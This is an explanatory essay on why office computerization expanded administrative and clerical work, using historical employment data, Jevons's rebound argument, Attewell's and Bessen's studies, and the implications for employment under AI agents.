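# Why office computerization expanded administrative work and what that predicts for AI agents

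## Office work before and after the computer

Administrative work is the work of recording, coordinating, justifying or checking what an organization does. Clerks, managers and professionals all do some of it. A nurse does administrative work when filling in a chart, as does a sales director when writing a monthly report. Clerical work is the part done by office support staff such as typists, bookkeepers, file clerks and data-entry operators. American companies began installing electronic computers for clerical work in 1954, largely because they hoped to need fewer clerks. But paperwork kept growing, as did the numbers of clerks and managers. The clerical share of employment began to fall only after about 1980.

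The history of office computerization is relevant to forecasts about AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. An agent can draft a letter, file a claim and then update the ledger. Offices that adopt agents may need fewer people, or they may end up with many more letters and claims and need people to handle them. The second outcome is closer to what happened in the computer's first decades.

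### Volume, hours and jobs

Arguments about office machines easily go wrong because people count different things. Suppose ten clerks, each working forty hours a week, send a total of 1,000 letters a week. The office buys better machines, and a year later the same ten clerks send 2,000 letters a week in the same hours. Volume, the number of documents or cases an office processes in a period, has doubled, while employment is still ten and total hours are still 400 a week. Labour productivity, here letters per hour, has risen from 2.5 to 5. It would be correct to report either that paperwork had doubled or that the payroll had not changed.

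If the office had still wanted only 1,000 letters, five clerks could have written them with the better machines, but 3,000 letters would have required fifteen clerks. The number of jobs can also change separately from the hours worked. If managers start typing their own letters, the office may lose a typist even though it spends as many hours on letters as before.

### Machines before the computer

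American offices before the Civil War had four kinds of clerical worker: copyists, bookkeepers, messengers and clerks. *Woman's Place Is at the Typewriter* (Davies, 1982) traces how the typewriter entered the office. Remington, a gunmaker, finished its first typewriters in 1874. They cost $125 each, and only 400 had sold by the end of the year. By 1886 the industry was making 15,000 a year. *The Division of Labor, Coordination, and the Demand for Information Processing* (Michaels, 2006) reports that more than 140,000 were sold in 1900 alone.

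Offices adopted other equipment along with the typewriter. Carbon paper, which did not work with the pens of the time, let a typist make several copies at once. Vertical files, a novelty at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, replaced pigeonhole desks and flat cabinets, which had made papers hard to retrieve. The number of telephones per person grew by about 16 percent a year from 1880 to 1910. Large offices later added punched-card equipment, which recorded data as holes in cards, sorted the cards and printed totals from them.

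Growth rates that Michaels collected imply that the output of fine writing paper per head more than tripled between 1890 and 1910, and that the post office carried over six times as many items in 1910 as in 1874. Clerks made up about 1 percent of manufacturing workers in 1880 and over 6 percent in 1910. So half a century before the first business computer, documents had already become cheaper and more numerous, and more people had been employed to handle them.

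### What Diebold promised and what offices got

In 1952 the management theorist John Diebold published *Automation*, which made the word familiar. He wrote that clerical procedures "have been designed largely in terms of human limitations". The electronic computer, until then used for code-breaking and weapons calculations, would free offices from those limits by handling information faster and more reliably than clerks could. The historian Jason Resnikoff, in Zocalo Public Square's *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder*, attributes the book's appeal to employers' worries about labor costs and unions. Firms had hired clerks in great numbers after the war, most of them women on low pay, and bought computers hoping to need fewer.

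Computers spread slowly. The first installation in a business firm was in 1954, and there were about 1,000 medium and large systems by early 1958, according to Paschell and Willis's guide for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers* (1958). A large system cost more than a million dollars to buy, or at least $25,000 a month to rent. Government agencies, insurers and utilities led adoption because they had the most routine paperwork. A utility's computer could prepare bills for many thousands of customers a month, printing each customer's name and address, listing the charges, adding the taxes and calculating the total.

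People still had to enter data by hand. Keypunch operators typed it onto cards or tape, which the computer then processed in batches. Companies that moved from punched-card equipment to computers usually kept their keypunch operators and retrained typists if they needed more. Resnikoff quotes a manager in the late 1950s who complained that "the magnitude of paperwork now is breaking all records" and that the office had as many clerks and keypunch operators as before.

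Resnikoff adds that the work got harder. Mary Roberge, a clerk at a Massachusetts insurance company in the 1950s, described strictly limited bathroom breaks, no coffee breaks and endless filing and refiling of IBM cards, for $47.50 a week. A few recollections cannot establish how common this was, but they suggest a faster pace of work, which does not show up in head counts because it raises output per hour without changing hours or jobs.

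*Occupational Employment Statistics 1960-66* (Gartaganis 1968), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own compilation, gives 7.2 million clerical workers in 1947 and 8.84 million in 1956. That is a rise of 23 percent, while total employment rose 12 percent. Resnikoff writes that clerical employment doubled over the same period, from 4.5 to 9 million. His 1956 figure is about right, but his 1947 figure is far too low and may be the 1950 census count of *women* in clerical jobs, which was also 4.5 million. The corrected figures still fit his broader point that offices were not reducing their clerical staff, but they are weak evidence about the effect of computers, because no business had one for most of those nine years.

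### How many clerks

The census gives a longer view. These are the counts in the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* and the detailed occupation tables that go with it, with percentages worked out from them:

| Year | Clerical workers (millions) | Share of all workers | Women among clerical workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.88 | 3.0% | 24% |
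| 1910 | 1.99 | 5.3% | 35% |
| 1920 | 3.39 | 8.0% | 48% |
| 1930 | 4.34 | 8.9% | 52% |
| 1940 | 4.98 | 9.6% | 54% |
| 1950 | 7.23 | 12.3% | 62% |
| 1960 | 9.62 | 14.1% | 68% |
| 1970 | 14.21 | 17.8% | 74% |

The Bureau revised its occupational categories over time, and the 1970 count starts at age 16, while earlier counts start at 14, so only large differences are meaningful. Clerks rose from 3 percent of workers to over 12 percent before any business owned an electronic computer. Their number grew by 45 percent in the 1940s, by 33 percent in the 1950s, when the first computers arrived, and by 40 to 50 percent in the 1960s.

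For the years since, economists mostly use the category of office and administrative support. NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of research by Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe, puts these jobs at just under 12 percent of US employment in 1950 and about 17 percent at their peak in 1980. By 2019 the share had fallen back to its 1950s level. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) gives a higher peak, one worker in five in 1980. It uses census definitions that include bank tellers, insurance adjusters, postal clerks and teachers' aides, so part of the gap is probably due to differences in who counts as a clerk. These figures are shares of a workforce that grew, so 12 percent in 2019 is far more people than 12 percent in 1950.

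### Rival explanations for the growth

Paschell and Willis attributed the rise in clerical jobs to the growing volume and complexity of the work in expanding industries and government agencies. That is surely part of the explanation, but it doesn't show why office work grew faster than everything else. Historians and economists have offered several explanations for that, none of which involves computers.

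Davies attributes the growth of office work to the size of firms. A small butcher can keep a list of who owes him money and how much beef is due each week. A national meat-packer has to know how many cattle are in pens in Omaha, what the slaughterhouse workers earn and where the refrigerated railway cars are, and its managers need up-to-date written records of all of it. As firms grew, they split into departments and divided clerical work among billing clerks, file clerks and shipping clerks. On this account, office machines came after firms had grown. William Austin Burt had a working writing machine by 1829 but found nobody to finance it, partly because it was slower than a pen. Davies thinks the more fundamental reason was that offices with a handful of clerks had no use for one. Investors put money into typewriters only in the 1870s, when offices had begun to expand.

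Michaels's data only partly support this account. Across manufacturing industries around 1900, he found no correlation between average plant size and the employment of clerks. But average plant size is a poor measure of firm size, because a company with forty small plants and a large head office would have many clerks and a low average plant size. Michaels allows that the growth of firms may have added to the demand for clerks.

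The economy's shift towards services matters more after the war. Insurance, finance, government and utilities employ many clerks for each worker of other kinds, so when these sectors grow, the clerical share of all employment rises even if no single office changes how it works. As a rough check, Michaels's percentages imply that American manufacturers employed about 3.1 million clerks in 1960 and 3.4 million in 1970, while the census count of clerks in the whole economy rose by at least 4 million. Less than a tenth of the new clerical jobs were therefore in manufacturing, where the clerical share had peaked at 14.4 percent in 1960. Offices in service industries may also have taken on more clerks for a given amount of business, and these figures cannot separate that effect from the growth of the industries themselves.

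Cheap female labour is another possible explanation. Women were a quarter of clerical workers in 1900 and three quarters in 1970, and employers could pay them less than men. Rotella (1981), in *The Transformation of the American Office*, found that the shift from male to female clerks closely followed the adoption of office machines and routine methods. She argues that the new methods reduced the need for firm-specific skills, so an employer could hire a typist trained elsewhere and lose little if she left after a few years. If she is right, machines and low wages worked together, and it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

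Wage data suggest that cheap labour was not the original cause of the growth in clerical work. Around 1890, clerks in manufacturing earned almost twice as much as other manufacturing workers, and Michaels found that this premium held steady or rose slightly up to 1910 while the number of clerks multiplied. If a growing supply of cheap applicants had driven the hiring, clerks' relative pay should have fallen. Most of the new clerical jobs in manufacturing up to 1910 also went to men. Low pay for women may have helped the expansion later, but employers already wanted many more clerks when clerks were still expensive to hire.

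Michaels's own explanation is the division of labour. When a product passes through the hands of many kinds of specialist, somebody has to keep track of who does what, with which materials and by when, and that takes records. To test this he needed a measure of how finely an industry divides its work. He took the share of its workers in each occupation, squared the shares, added them up (a sum known as the Herfindahl index) and subtracted the result from one:

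complexity = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

An industry where everyone does the same job scores 0, one with two equally large occupations scores 0.5, and one with ten scores 0.9. Michaels left managers, clerks, accountants and auditors out of the calculation because including them would make an industry with many kinds of office worker look complex by definition. Clothing and textiles scored low, and makers of transport equipment scored high.

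More complex industries employed a larger share of clerks. An industry one standard deviation above the average in complexity had a clerical share about 1.6 percentage points higher in 1910, 2.9 points higher in 1960 and 1 point higher in 2000. The causation could run the other way, since good records let a firm divide its work more finely. To address this, Michaels ranked industries by their complexity in 1880, when manufacturers had hardly any clerks. Over the next thirty years, the clerical share grew by one to two percentage points more for each standard deviation of complexity. This makes reverse causation less likely, though Michaels does not claim to have ruled it out.

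His model also explains how the same kind of machine can first create clerical jobs and later remove them. A firm can leave coordination to its foremen, who keep no records and make costly mistakes, or it can pay for clerks and equipment to produce information. If it chooses information, the amount it needs is proportional to the number of production workers multiplied by the number of different tasks they do. When equipment is expensive, many firms rely on foremen. When its price falls, they start keeping records and hire their first clerks. After that, further price falls only lead them to replace clerks with machines. The pattern fits manufacturing fairly well. Clerks multiplied in the age of the typewriter and the telephone, and after 1960 their share shrank, fastest in the more complex industries.

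The model fixes the amount of information each firm needs, so it cannot account for a manager who orders twice as many reports because they have become cheaper to produce. Growing complexity also explains little of the expansion after the war. Average complexity in manufacturing nearly doubled between 1880 and 1910, from 0.36 to 0.68. Based on the relationship Michaels estimated for 1910, that increase would account for about three of the five percentage points by which the clerical share rose, though he is cautious about such comparisons over time. Between 1950 and 1970, however, average complexity barely moved, from 0.71 to 0.72, while the clerical share of manufacturing rose from 11.3 to 14 percent. The division of labour is a good guide to which industries employ clerks, but explaining the growth in the computer's first two decades requires looking at services and perhaps at the computer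 itself.

### What it would take to credit the computer

Almost nobody recorded how many bills, letters and reports offices produced before and after they installed a computer, although that is the obvious thing to measure. When Hunt and Hunt studied the effect of technology on clerical jobs in 1986, they had no data on clerical output or on the equipment clerks used, so they had to work indirectly from employment figures. Those figures alone would look the same for an office that doubled its letters with the same staff and for one where nothing changed.

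The timing makes it hard to attribute the growth directly to computers. Michaels cites estimates that the country had fewer than 75,000 computers in 1970 and bought about 875,000 over the next ten years. Most of the rise in the clerical share came while computers were scarce, and the share peaked as they were becoming common. The early machines may have had more influence than their number suggests, since they were in the organizations with the most paperwork. But those organizations bought computers because they had so much paperwork, so finding more clerks where there were more computers would prove little about what computers caused. Similarly, the typewriter's success in large offices does not prove that typewriters made offices large.

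A fair test would compare offices that installed computers with similar offices that did not, and would separate the bills and letters they were producing anyway from those they produced only because processing had become cheap. The closest evidence from the period is *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960), a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of 20 offices that had installed large computers. The computers saved labour on the tasks they took over. In the affected units, which had about 2,800 employees in all, staff numbers fell by about 25 percent within a year. Only nine people were laid off. About a third moved to other positions, and close to a sixth quit, retired, died or went on leave.

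Total office employment still rose by an average of 7 percent at the 17 offices with figures for the four years to December 1957, while the number of clerical workers in the country rose by 15 percent. Employment grew faster than the national figure at six of the offices and fell at four. Weinberg also reported that computers created clerical work as well as absorbing it, because some offices began to process data that had been too expensive to collect before.

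Offices with computers grew, on average, eight percentage points less than the rest of the country, but this is weak evidence against the computer having created substantial extra work. The affected units held only about 5 percent of these offices' staff, so cutting a quarter of their jobs would reduce total staff by little more than 1 percent. Most of the gap must have had other causes, such as slower growth in the business of large, established companies, and those causes could easily have hidden a modest amount of new work that the computer had created.

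## When cheaper processing raises the amount of work

Some of the offices that Weinberg surveyed used their computers to process data that had cost too much to collect before. The economist William Stanley Jevons had described the same response to falling costs in *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about how long Britain's coal would last. Jevons expected better engines and furnaces to increase coal use, while many people hoped they would make the supply last longer, since even a good steam engine got only about a sixth of the possible work out of its coal. He called it "a confusion of ideas" to think that using coal economically meant using less of it.

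An industry's coal use is the number of its works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. Suppose ironmasters learn to smelt with less coal. Each furnace burns less, but the trade becomes more profitable and attracts new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and customers buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that total coal use rises. Jevons argued that even if this doesn't happen within one industry, that industry's growth will stimulate others that burn coal.

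In Scotland, the coal needed to make a ton of iron fell by more than two thirds, while total coal consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Better furnaces surely explain only part of this growth, because Britain was building its railways in the same decades. Jevons also wrote that Thomas Savery's early steam engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high", meaning that it was too wasteful to be worth running.

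He did not apply the argument to everything. Household fires burned about a third of the country's coal, and he accepted that if people put up with colder homes, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground.

Economists now call the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use the rebound. A rebound so large that total use rises is a Jevons effect. Jevons presented coal as another case of a pattern already known in labour. He wrote that new machinery puts people out of work for a time, but the cheaper products sell so well that employment eventually grows. His example was the seamstress, who often earned more after the sewing machine arrived.

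### A rule for labour

The hours an office works equal the volume of its work divided by its output per hour. If a machine multiplies output per hour by g, and volume grows by a factor of v, then

hours after ÷ hours before = v ÷ g

In the office with ten letter-writing clerks, g was 2, so it would need five clerks if v was 1, ten if v was 2 and fifteen if v was 3.

How far v rises depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people want when its cost falls by one percent. If the cost of a letter falls in step with the labour that goes into it, an elasticity of e means that v = g^e, and so

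hours after ÷ hours before = g^e ÷ g = g^(e − 1)

Hours rise if e is greater than 1, fall if it is less than 1, and stay the same if it is exactly 1.

| Elasticity | Volume when output per hour doubles | Hours | Volume when output per hour rises tenfold | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.71 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
| 0.9 | × 1.9 | × 0.93 | × 7.9 | × 0.79 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1 |
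| 1.5 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 | × 32 | × 3.2 |

With an elasticity of 0.9, an office that processes paperwork ten times faster will produce almost eight times as much of it and still need a fifth fewer hours. The elasticity determines whether hours rise or fall, and greater speed only makes that change larger, so neither growth in paperwork nor a very fast machine is enough to show whether office jobs are safe.

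The threshold of 1 assumes that labour is the whole cost of a document. If wages are half the cost, doubling output per hour cuts the total by only a quarter, even if the machine is free. Demand would have to double in response to that 25 percent price cut to keep the same staff busy, which takes a price elasticity of about 2.4. To avoid this complication, we use e to mean the response of volume to output per worker.

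### Attewell's 489 computer applications

Some well-known forecasts greatly overestimated how many office jobs computers would eliminate. In 1986 the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin put engineering estimates of the labour that computers would save into a model of the whole American economy. They predicted 11 million fewer jobs by 1990 and 20 million fewer by 2000. The sociologist Paul Attewell points out in *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* that the predicted losses of clerical and administrative jobs did not occur. He thinks one reason is that computers brought a rapid increase in paperwork and its electronic equivalent.

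His evidence comes from a study of 187 firms in the New York area, which is unusual in having figures for both g and v. He looked at individual applications, meaning computerized tasks that belonged to particular employees. One application might handle bills owed and bills due, while another took orders, checked the stock and printed shipping slips. For 489 of them he had complete data. Managers reported that output per worker had risen by an average of 78 percent compared with the previous technology, and that the volume of work had risen by 76 percent. By the rule above,

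1.76 ÷ 1.78 = 0.99

so the labour needed fell by about 1 percent. If volume had not changed, it would have fallen by 44 percent. The value of e that fits these numbers is ln 1.76 ÷ ln 1.78, or about 0.98.

Attewell also found that employment on the task shrank in 19 percent of applications, grew in 20 percent and stayed the same in 61 percent. The losses equalled 1.7 percent of all jobs at these firms and the gains 3 percent, a net increase of 1.3 percent. This is compatible with a 1 percent fall in the labour needed per application, because the job counts cover every application rather than the 489 with complete data, and an average across applications probably gives a system with two users as much weight as one with fifty.

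The result looks very different from Weinberg's, where the units that received a computer lost a quarter of their staff within a year. Time may explain part of the difference, because an office can move clerks off a task as soon as the machine works, but customers and managers need longer to discover what else they want from it.

The elasticity of demand for office work was 0.98 only if the lower cost caused all of the extra volume, but firms often buy a new system because their business is growing. Suppose the volume of work would have grown by 40 percent with the old technology. The computer would then account for a rise of only 26 percent (1.76 ÷ 1.40), and the elasticity would be about 0.4. The firms would be employing 29 percent fewer people on these tasks than they would have needed without computers, even though the number of jobs would not have visibly fallen.

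Arithmetic also pushes the figure towards 1. When the number of workers stays the same, as it did in most of these applications, output per worker and total volume must rise by the same percentage, whatever the cause. An e of 0.98 therefore mostly reflects the fact that staffing barely changed. The numbers are also estimates by managers, who may have overstated the gains from systems they had chosen. Still, the study does show that large gains in output per worker went together with almost no net loss of jobs.

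The office also differs from the market for pig iron, where buyers pay for what they use. Attewell observes that employees rarely pay the full cost of the computing they use. They notice their own effort instead, so an employee who can produce a report in five minutes may do so regardless of how much computer time and colleagues' reading time it takes up. Demand can therefore grow much faster than it would if somebody had to pay for each document, and some of the additional documents may be worth less than they cost the firm.

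### The rise and fall of office paper

The growth of paper is easier to follow in the statistics than the growth of paperwork. World consumption of paper doubled between 1980 and 2000, and American consumption per worker rose by half in the 1990s, according to a newspaper column reprinted by Beattie's Book Blog (2011). This happened even though computers were supposed to make the office paperless. Sellen and Harper report in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2002) that adopting email raised an organization's paper consumption by an average of 40 percent.

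That number is famous, but it cannot have been typical for long. Email was spreading quickly in the late 1990s, and consumption of common office paper rose by only 14.7 percent between 1995 and 2000, according to the same book, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes. Still, almost everybody had expected paper use to fall, and it rose.

In 2006 the sociologist Richard York proposed two explanations for the rise in paper consumption. One was a Jevons effect, in which more efficient use of paper made it cheaper to use and so increased consumption. The other was that a substitute can increase the use of the thing it was meant to replace. Electronic files were a substitute for paper files, but they also gave people much more to print.

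York's second explanation is easier to see if we split paper consumption, as Jevons split coal consumption, into two factors, the number of documents and the average number of sheets printed for each. Email multiplied the documents that reached every desk. Many recipients kept printing them because reading on a screen was unpleasant and because, as Allwork.Space's *Is the paperless office back on track* (2013) notes, better printers and copiers had made bulk printing easy.

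Sellen and Harper ended their book by predicting that the paperless office would remain a myth "for many years to come" (quoted in CMSWire's *Sending out a paper plane*), but Sellen had changed her mind by 2014. The trend was probably already turning when they made the prediction. Allwork.Space, citing *The Economist*, reports that the world's use of office paper has fallen since 2000. In 2005, The Christian Science Monitor's *What ever happened to the paperless office?* described secretaries who no longer did any filing and data that never left the computer. It also mentioned a weak job market for white-collar workers, who use most of the paper.

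The recession of 2008 hastened the decline. North Americans used 24 percent less paper of all kinds in 2009 than in 2006, and an industry report cited by Conversable Economist attributes much of this drop to companies reviewing their paper use to save money. According to IEA's *Pulp and Paper*, world production of newsprint and of printing and writing paper fell by 2.4 percent a year from 2010 to 2017 and by 8.6 percent a year from 2018 to 2020. The total drop was roughly a third, partly due to the pandemic. Total paper production still reached a record in 2021 because the world needed more packaging.

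Briscoe (2022), in *The paperless office twenty years later*, used United Nations data to track paper consumption since Sellen and Harper wrote. Consumption had levelled off worldwide and was falling in most regions, steeply in some. Briscoe says this happened because the substitutes for paper had improved, especially with smartphones and mobile internet, and because people and organizations had had time to change their habits.

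Neither reason requires anyone to want fewer documents. Paper use fell because people stopped printing, even as the number of documents grew. Clerks could lose their work in the same way. Their hours equal the number of documents multiplied by the time they spend on each, so if software takes over nearly all of that time, even a huge increase in documents will not restore those hours.

### How demand fills up

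Growth can also stop because people have as much of something as they want. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), James Bessen studied this in the American cotton textile, steel and car industries. Output per hour in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times the labour. The effect reversed in the following century. Makers of cotton and synthetic fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and in steel the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of these losses, mostly the later ones.

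In textiles and steel, jobs multiplied and later disappeared, although productivity grew at similar rates in both periods, as Bessen points out in *Automation and jobs*. The reversal came from a change in how customers responded to lower prices, not from faster automation. In the early 1800s an average adult owned one set of clothes, and as cloth got cheaper, people bought a second and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, so as cloth kept getting cheaper they bought only a little more of it, some for curtains and upholstery.

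His model ranks all the possible uses of a product by what each is worth to the buyer, who pays for every use worth more than the price. At a price p, the elasticity of demand is

e = p × f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p))

where f(p) measures how densely uses cluster around the value p, and 1 − F(p) is the share of uses worth more than p. When the price is high, the buyer has few uses so far and a small price cut adds many in proportion. When it is low, almost every use is already in the total.

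The same reasoning applies to an office. Suppose its managers can think of 100 different monthly reports, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100. Clerks cost $20 an hour, and there are no other expenses.

| Hours per report | Cost per report | Reports ordered | Total hours | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | $80 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 3 | $60 | 40 | 120 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | $50 | 50 | 125 | 1 |
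| 2 | $40 | 60 | 120 | 0.67 |
| 1 | $20 | 80 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | $10 | 90 | 45 | 0.11 |

When a report takes five hours to write, the office orders none and employs nobody to write them. Savery's engine similarly burned no coal, because it needed too much to be worth running. As each report takes less time, the clerks' total hours climb to 125 and then fall, even though the number of reports keeps rising. Someone who saw only the period of rising hours would conclude that better machines create clerical work.

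Clerical work also grows and then shrinks in Michaels's model, but there each firm's need for information is fixed. In Bessen's model, each buyer orders more as the price falls, though each further price cut increases orders by less.

Bessen's estimated elasticities fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He calls these estimates very rough. The model tracks employment in the three industries closely for long periods, though a flexible curve will usually fit a few smooth trends well. He did not estimate elasticities for letters or reports.

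Demand for office documents may be harder to satisfy than demand for shirts. The list of 100 possible reports is fixed in the example, but in a real office new software gives people ideas for reports that nobody had thought of, and a letter from one firm may oblige another to reply. Jevons similarly wrote that Britain could not keep doubling the length of its railways, but he saw no limit to new uses for coal. Demand for each kind of document can therefore reach its limit while total demand keeps growing, as long as people keep inventing new kinds.

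### Will AI do the same for knowledge work?

In the December 2025 essay *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the online document company Box, argued that AI will make it worthwhile to do many things that offices now leave undone. His examples, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), include reviewing contracts that nobody would have reviewed and starting software projects that nobody would have started. His historical evidence is marketing, where jobs grew more than fivefold in fifty years while technology made the work far more efficient. Advertising had once been for the largest companies, but cheaper tools let small ones advertise too.

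This is a good example of demand at the high-price end of Bessen's curve, where many more people would buy if the price fell. It is weaker evidence of how efficiency affects jobs in general, because the whole workforce grew over those fifty years and Levie chose an occupation that had done well. Choosing typists instead could have suggested the opposite conclusion.

In April 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, made the bolder prediction that cheaper legal, financial and consulting services will attract so many new customers that employment in these fields will grow (Angelo, 2026, *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*). He calls this the "Jevons employment effect". Angelo objects that much of the demand may already be met, and that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting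 industry grew.

Writers already disagreed about how elastic the demand for professional work is. The essayist David Oks thinks people underestimate its elasticity. His critic Clay Wren replies that legal document review and tax preparation are bounded markets, where higher productivity means fewer staff. Arachne Mag's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* agrees with Oks and cites an AI tool for drafting and negotiating contracts, which the law firm A&O Shearman launched in 2023 and hundreds of firms now use. The tool's adoption is evidence of demand for contracts drafted with AI, but it would support Slok only if those contracts also took more hours of lawyers' time in total.

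Slok's comparison may fail because it puts labour in the place of coal. Even an efficient steam engine burned some coal for every gallon it pumped, so enough extra pumping required extra coal. An AI agent may be able to produce an extra memo with no human labour. Levie forecasts that the use of tokens will multiply, tokens being the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and price what their models read and write. That could happen while the total hours of human work fall.

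Suppose a legal department reviews 100 contracts a month and spends five hours on each, or 500 hours in all. With an AI agent doing most of the work, a lawyer needs only half an hour per contract, and the department decides to review 400 a month. Total hours fall to 200, although the department reviews four times as many contracts and uses many tokens where it used none before. If each contract instead took two hours of a lawyer's time, the same 400 would require 800 hours, and the department would have to hire. Whether total hours rise or fall depends largely on how long people spend checking each document.

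The Jevons effect is already plain in computation. Analysts at the consultancy Bain, cited in Fortune (2026), found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number consumed grew by 450 percent, so total spending must have risen to about 2.75 times its earlier level. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about 2.5, but they have the same weakness as Attewell's. AI models also improved during the year, and the Bain analysts think that companies felt compelled to upgrade.

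AI bills are large enough that some employers are resisting them. One company has capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios that computing costs his team far more than its staff do. His deep learning team is not a typical office, but it shows how far spending can move from people to machines.

Similarly, Attewell argued that demand for computing in the earlier period had an elasticity above 1, so firms spent more on processing in total as each unit got cheaper. Across the 489 applications he studied, the labour needed stayed almost the same. The use of computers therefore showed a clear Jevons effect, but the use of clerks showed at most a very large rebound.

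The evidence so far on human labour in the AI period looks much like his. In a Gartner survey of customer service leaders, cited by Arachne Mag, 20 percent had reduced staff because of AI, while 55 percent reported stable staffing and higher customer volumes. A study of 12,000 European firms found that those adopting AI raised their productivity by 4 percent without cutting headcount, so their output must also have risen by about 4 percent. As with the New York firms, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the extra output AI caused. A 4 percent gain is also too small to test the rule, because even with an elasticity of 0.5 it would reduce staff by only 2 percent, which ordinary growth could easily hide.

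Data on occupations are mixed. Angelo cites a Vanguard report from December 2025, which found that jobs and real wages grew faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labour market. He also cites a Dallas Fed study from January 2026, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent since 2022, mainly because fewer of them were entering those jobs. Both findings can be true if employers are keeping experienced staff and giving AI the work that beginners used to do. But figures on jobs and wages don't measure how many contracts, tax returns or memos these occupations produced, so they can't show whether beginners' employment fell because demand for the work hardly grew, or because it grew a lot and AI did the extra work.

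## How easier writing led to more drafts and more messages

Figures on jobs and output cannot show how people use the time a new tool saves them. Office writers can use up that time by polishing the same document or by sending more and longer messages. They rarely bear the full burden of what they write, since other people have to spend time reading it.

### Saved time that went into polish

Suppose a letter takes an hour to write, and a word processor cuts this to half an hour. If the writer spends the other half hour improving the wording and layout, the office sends as many letters as before and spends as many hours on them, so its labour productivity has not changed. An estimate based only on the machine's speed would wrongly count that half hour as saved.

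Attewell describes employees who carefully formatted and illustrated even the most routine memos and searched for typing errors that would hardly have bothered a reader. Documents also went through more drafts, because each new draft took little effort.

He cites an experiment from the early 1980s in which Card and colleagues compared people composing on a word processor with people writing by hand. The word-processor group made nearly five times as many changes. Some of these corrected errors or adjusted margins and fonts, but the largest difference was in how much people refined the text. Independent experts in composition judged that fewer than half of the refinements made the text easier to understand. Overall, the word-processed documents were no better than the handwritten ones.

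The experiment is good evidence that the extra revision didn't improve the documents, but we can't tell from the fivefold difference in the number of changes how much time it took. Changing a word on a screen takes seconds, while on paper it may mean copying out the page again. People writing by hand may also have worked out more of each sentence before writing it down.

Pentland's 1989 study, which Attewell also describes, comes closer to measuring time. Pentland asked more than a thousand US Internal Revenue Service auditors who used laptops how productive they were and how good their work was, then compared their answers with objective measures from the case files, including the average time per case. Auditors who used the software more did not say they worked faster, but for almost every program they said they did better work. The files showed no gain in quality. No program was associated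 with higher productivity, and several were associated with lower productivity.

Many staff believed that a word-processed report carried more authority and would make taxpayers more willing to accept an unfavourable result. Auditors therefore used word processing more in large and contested cases, but it had no effect on the outcome of those cases.

This habit makes the finding on productivity less certain. Large and contested cases probably take longer whatever the auditor writes with, so heavy software use could coincide with slow cases without causing the delay. Attewell mentions adjustments for the auditors' experience and background, but these would not remove differences between cases. The same problem could have hidden a small benefit to quality. Both studies do show that writers are poor judges of whether their extra effort has improved anything, which helps explain why they keep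 making it.

Appearance also matters more to the writer than to the firm. A neatly typeset proposal may beat a plain one, but once all proposals look typeset, writers still spend time on formatting even though it no longer gives any of them an advantage.

### Messages that cost the reader more than the sender

With email, people began to write things they would once have said. Speech can be five times as fast as writing or typing, according to research by Gould and Boies that Attewell cites. Someone who types a question instead of asking it aloud can therefore lose time, even if typing has become much easier.

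Written messages also tend to be wordier. Colleagues talking face to face leave out what they both know, but a writer is more likely to spell it out. Gould and Boies found this difference even when the people composing the messages didn't have to type. People leaving a voice message for a listener were considerably faster than people dictating the same message for somebody to type and read.

In one office that Attewell observed, employees emailed colleagues who sat a few yards away because they had come to consider spoken interruptions rude. Managers at another organization emailed each other and then discussed the emails by phone with the text in front of them. These habits had benefits, such as a clear record or an undisturbed hour. Attewell had no figures on how much conversation had moved into writing, so the size of the loss is unknown.

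The cost to readers is easier to work out. The total time that an office spends on a message is

total minutes = w + n × r

where w is the time spent writing it, n is the number of readers and r is the time each of them spends on it. Suppose a manager used to spend half an hour on a typed memo to five people. By email, the same memo takes ten minutes to write, and the manager copies in fifteen more people because it takes no effort. Later an AI tool drafts it in three minutes but makes it twice as long.

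| Message | Minutes to write | Readers | Minutes per reader | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed memo | 30 | 5 | 4 | 50 |
| Email | 10 | 20 | 4 | 90 |
| Email drafted with AI | 3 | 20 | 8 | 163 |

The manager saves time at every step, but the office as a whole spends more. Email would have saved time overall if the manager had sent the message to fewer than ten people. Some of the fifteen additional readers may have learned something useful, so the extra time may not all have been wasted. But the manager has little reason to check, because the 80 minutes of reading take up other people's time. Economists call this kind of conflict between an employee's interests and the firm's a principal-agent problem.

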